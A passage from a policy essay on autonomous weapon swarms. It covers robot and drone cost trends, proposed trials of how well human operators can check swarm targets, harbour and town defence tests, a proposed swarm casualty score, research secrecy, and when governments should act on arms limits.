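Production volume matters because, in many industries, prices fall by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose manufacturers have built 20,000 ground robots like the Odyssey, and each doubling lowers the price by 20%. If each arriving robot killed five people, the price would have to fall to $16,500 to match aircraft at $3,300. Manufacturers would have to build about 200,000 robots in total to reach that price, which a country at war could conceivably do within a few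 years. To match $500 aircraft, the price would have to fall to $2,500, which would take about 73 million robots. So the price of autonomous aircraft affects the case for limiting ground robots as much as the price of the robots does.

If a working armed robot dog cost a few thousand dollars and factories were making tens of thousands a year, that would be a strong reason to limit armed ground robots. If ground robots stayed above $30,000 while autonomous aircraft got cheaper, there would be a stronger case for prioritizing limits on aircraft.

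### The point at which human control fails

The OFFSET trials showed that one commander could direct about a hundred robots, but not that the commander could check their targets. A new trial could randomly assign trained operators to swarms of 10, 25, 50, 100 and 250 unarmed vehicles. The operators should be people who did not help build the system. The software would propose targets, a few of them deliberately wrong, and the researchers would count how many mistakes the operators caught.

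Operators would look carefully at each proposed target if half were wrong, but they may stop looking if nearly all are right. Wrong proposals would therefore have to be rare in the trial, which would make it long. To tell reliably whether operators catch 95% or only 90% of wrong proposals, researchers would need about 435 of them for each swarm size. If one proposal in a hundred were wrong, each swarm size would require about 43,500 decisions, or about 121 hours at ten seconds each, which a few dozen operators could share.

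Operators also need to be able to stop an attack they have already approved. IPRI (2025), a Pakistani think tank, describes one model in which operators can halt a swarm within three seconds when the signal is strong, and another that allows up to 30 seconds when it is weak. In 30 seconds, a ground robot moving at 10 kilometres an hour covers about 83 metres, a boat at 70 kilometres an hour almost 600 metres, and a Kargu drone at its reported top speed 1.2 kilometres. The delay is therefore less dangerous for a ground robot, unless the robot has a gun and is already within range.

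Armed forces could run these trials with systems they already have. In January 2025, Sweden unveiled software from the defence company Saab meant to let soldiers control up to 100 uncrewed aircraft, according to Forecast International. A neutral body such as the ICRC could observe the trials and publish the error rates. If operators began to miss many mistakes with 25 vehicles, that would support limiting the number of vehicles per operator, which would affect a force of 91 boats as well as larger swarms. If a small team could still catch nearly all the mistakes with 250, size alone would be a weak reason to limit sea swarms.

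One successful trial would not be enough to approve a swarm for every setting. In his paper for the Observer Research Foundation, Kallenborn expects that certifying large swarms for changing surroundings will be extremely difficult. Swarms would need separate tests for jamming, bad weather and crowded streets.

### Defences for towns and harbours

Researchers could also use unarmed vehicles to test defences. An army could send ground robots into a mock town where sensors replaced people, and a navy could send boats towards a harbour closed to traffic. Civil-protection agencies and port authorities should help run the tests, because they know which barriers people would tolerate in daily life. The researchers would record how many vehicles got through, how much warning people would have had, and what the defences cost.

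The destroyer project is a useful model because the students compared each defence's benefits with its cost. Adding two rapid-fire guns to each ship lowered the average number of hits from 3.82 to 2.50. Equipping all 62 destroyers would have cost $816 million over 12 years, or about $13 million per ship. A town could make the same comparison for bollards, barriers and alarms.

If affordable barriers and half an hour's warning kept nine out of ten vehicles away from people, governments could reasonably fund defences before negotiating limits. If half the vehicles still got through a well-equipped harbour, limits would look more attractive. Researchers would need to repeat the tests every year or two because attackers adapt.

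### Testing the swarm score

Researchers could test Kallenborn's proposed swarm score by choosing a formula for it based on one year's attacks and checking how well it predicted deaths the next year. They should compare it with a much simpler predictor, the number of people within reach. The sea attacks already suggest that the score may predict deaths poorly, since five boats killed seven people on the *Sergei Kotov*, while three boats sank the *Contship Jet* and killed nobody.

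There are too few true swarms for researchers to rely on them alone. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's AI-linked groups have only three to eight drones each, so researchers would also have to study mass drone attacks. Hambling quotes Kallenborn as saying that any swarm of 10,000 or more armed drones should count as a WMD. That is over a thousand times the size of the largest of the Ukrainian groups, and nobody can check the score at that size.

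A score that predicted deaths to within a factor of three on land, at sea and in the air would be accurate enough to use in a treaty. If the number of people nearby predicted deaths better than the score did, a cap on the score would limit the wrong thing. A cap of 10,000 vehicles would do little to limit ground robots and boats, because 10,000 Odysseys would cost $350 million and 10,000 Magura boats would cost $2.7 billion.

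### What to keep secret

Some of this research could help an attacker. A casualty model good enough to guide a treaty could also show which attack would kill the most people, and a harbour test could reveal gaps in the defences. Researchers should not publish the settings that produced the highest death tolls, the routes the vehicles took, or the tricks that made the software misidentify targets. They should also hold back recent mission records that would reveal where units are.

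Researchers could still publish the method, the main assumptions, rounded results and the range of uncertainty. A finding such as "ground robots killed between a tenth and a third as many people as aircraft" would help negotiators without describing an attack. Reviewers with security clearance could check the full version. Even a ranking of the three domains might tell an attacker what to buy, but public prices and casualty reports already reveal much of that.

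But secrecy could let a government hide weak evidence. Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. American government advisers first recommended withholding the methods, then agreed to the publication of revised papers in 2012 after a long public argument. Swarm researchers would do better to agree on a review process before they have dangerous results.

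### Acting before the answers arrive

The best argument for acting early is that some measures stop working if governments wait. Choussat writes in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* that non-proliferation and investment in defences "can only work while the threat is still unrealized." Once armies have bought large swarms and companies depend on the orders, both will resist giving them up. Kallenborn also argued in his 2021 article that the debate shouldn't wait for a war or terrorist attack involving lethal swarms.

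But early predictions may be wrong. In the same article, Kallenborn suggested that swarms arguably already posed "a real risk". Verbruggen was more sceptical that year and has so far been more accurate, since Ukraine's AI-linked groups have only a handful of drones each. Kallenborn later wrote for the Modern War Institute that it was "too early to precisely forecast" how swarms would develop and spread. A treaty written now could restrict the wrong machines, and a badly chosen cap could make everything below it seem acceptable.

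A simple rule makes the choice clearer. Let *p* be the chance that limits turn out to be necessary, *L* the harm from having waited if they are, and *C* the cost of imposing them if they aren't. Acting early is better when

**p > C ÷ (C + L)**

If waiting would do nine times as much harm as an unnecessary limit, governments should act even if the chance that limits are needed is only a little over 10%. If waiting would do only twice as much harm, the chance has to be above a third. Nobody knows the size of these harms precisely, but they clearly differ from one measure to another.

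Reporting places little burden on states, so there is hardly any reason to delay it. Kallenborn suggests adding a category for unmanned systems to the UN arms register, with a separate entry for drones that can swarm. The decision is harder for export controls on swarming underwater drones, which he raises in the Modern War Institute article. These drones seem unlikely to expose missile submarines, but the harm could be enormous if they did. A cap on explosive boats is the easiest measure to postpone, because it could hurt an outnumbered navy and would probably save few lives.

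Negotiators have some time, because the UN expert group on autonomous weapons will meet through 2027 and 2028. Shipping records and a first set of prices could be ready within a year, and the trials of human control could be finished before the talks end. The full comparison of casualties would probably take longer, since it depends on data from the other studies.
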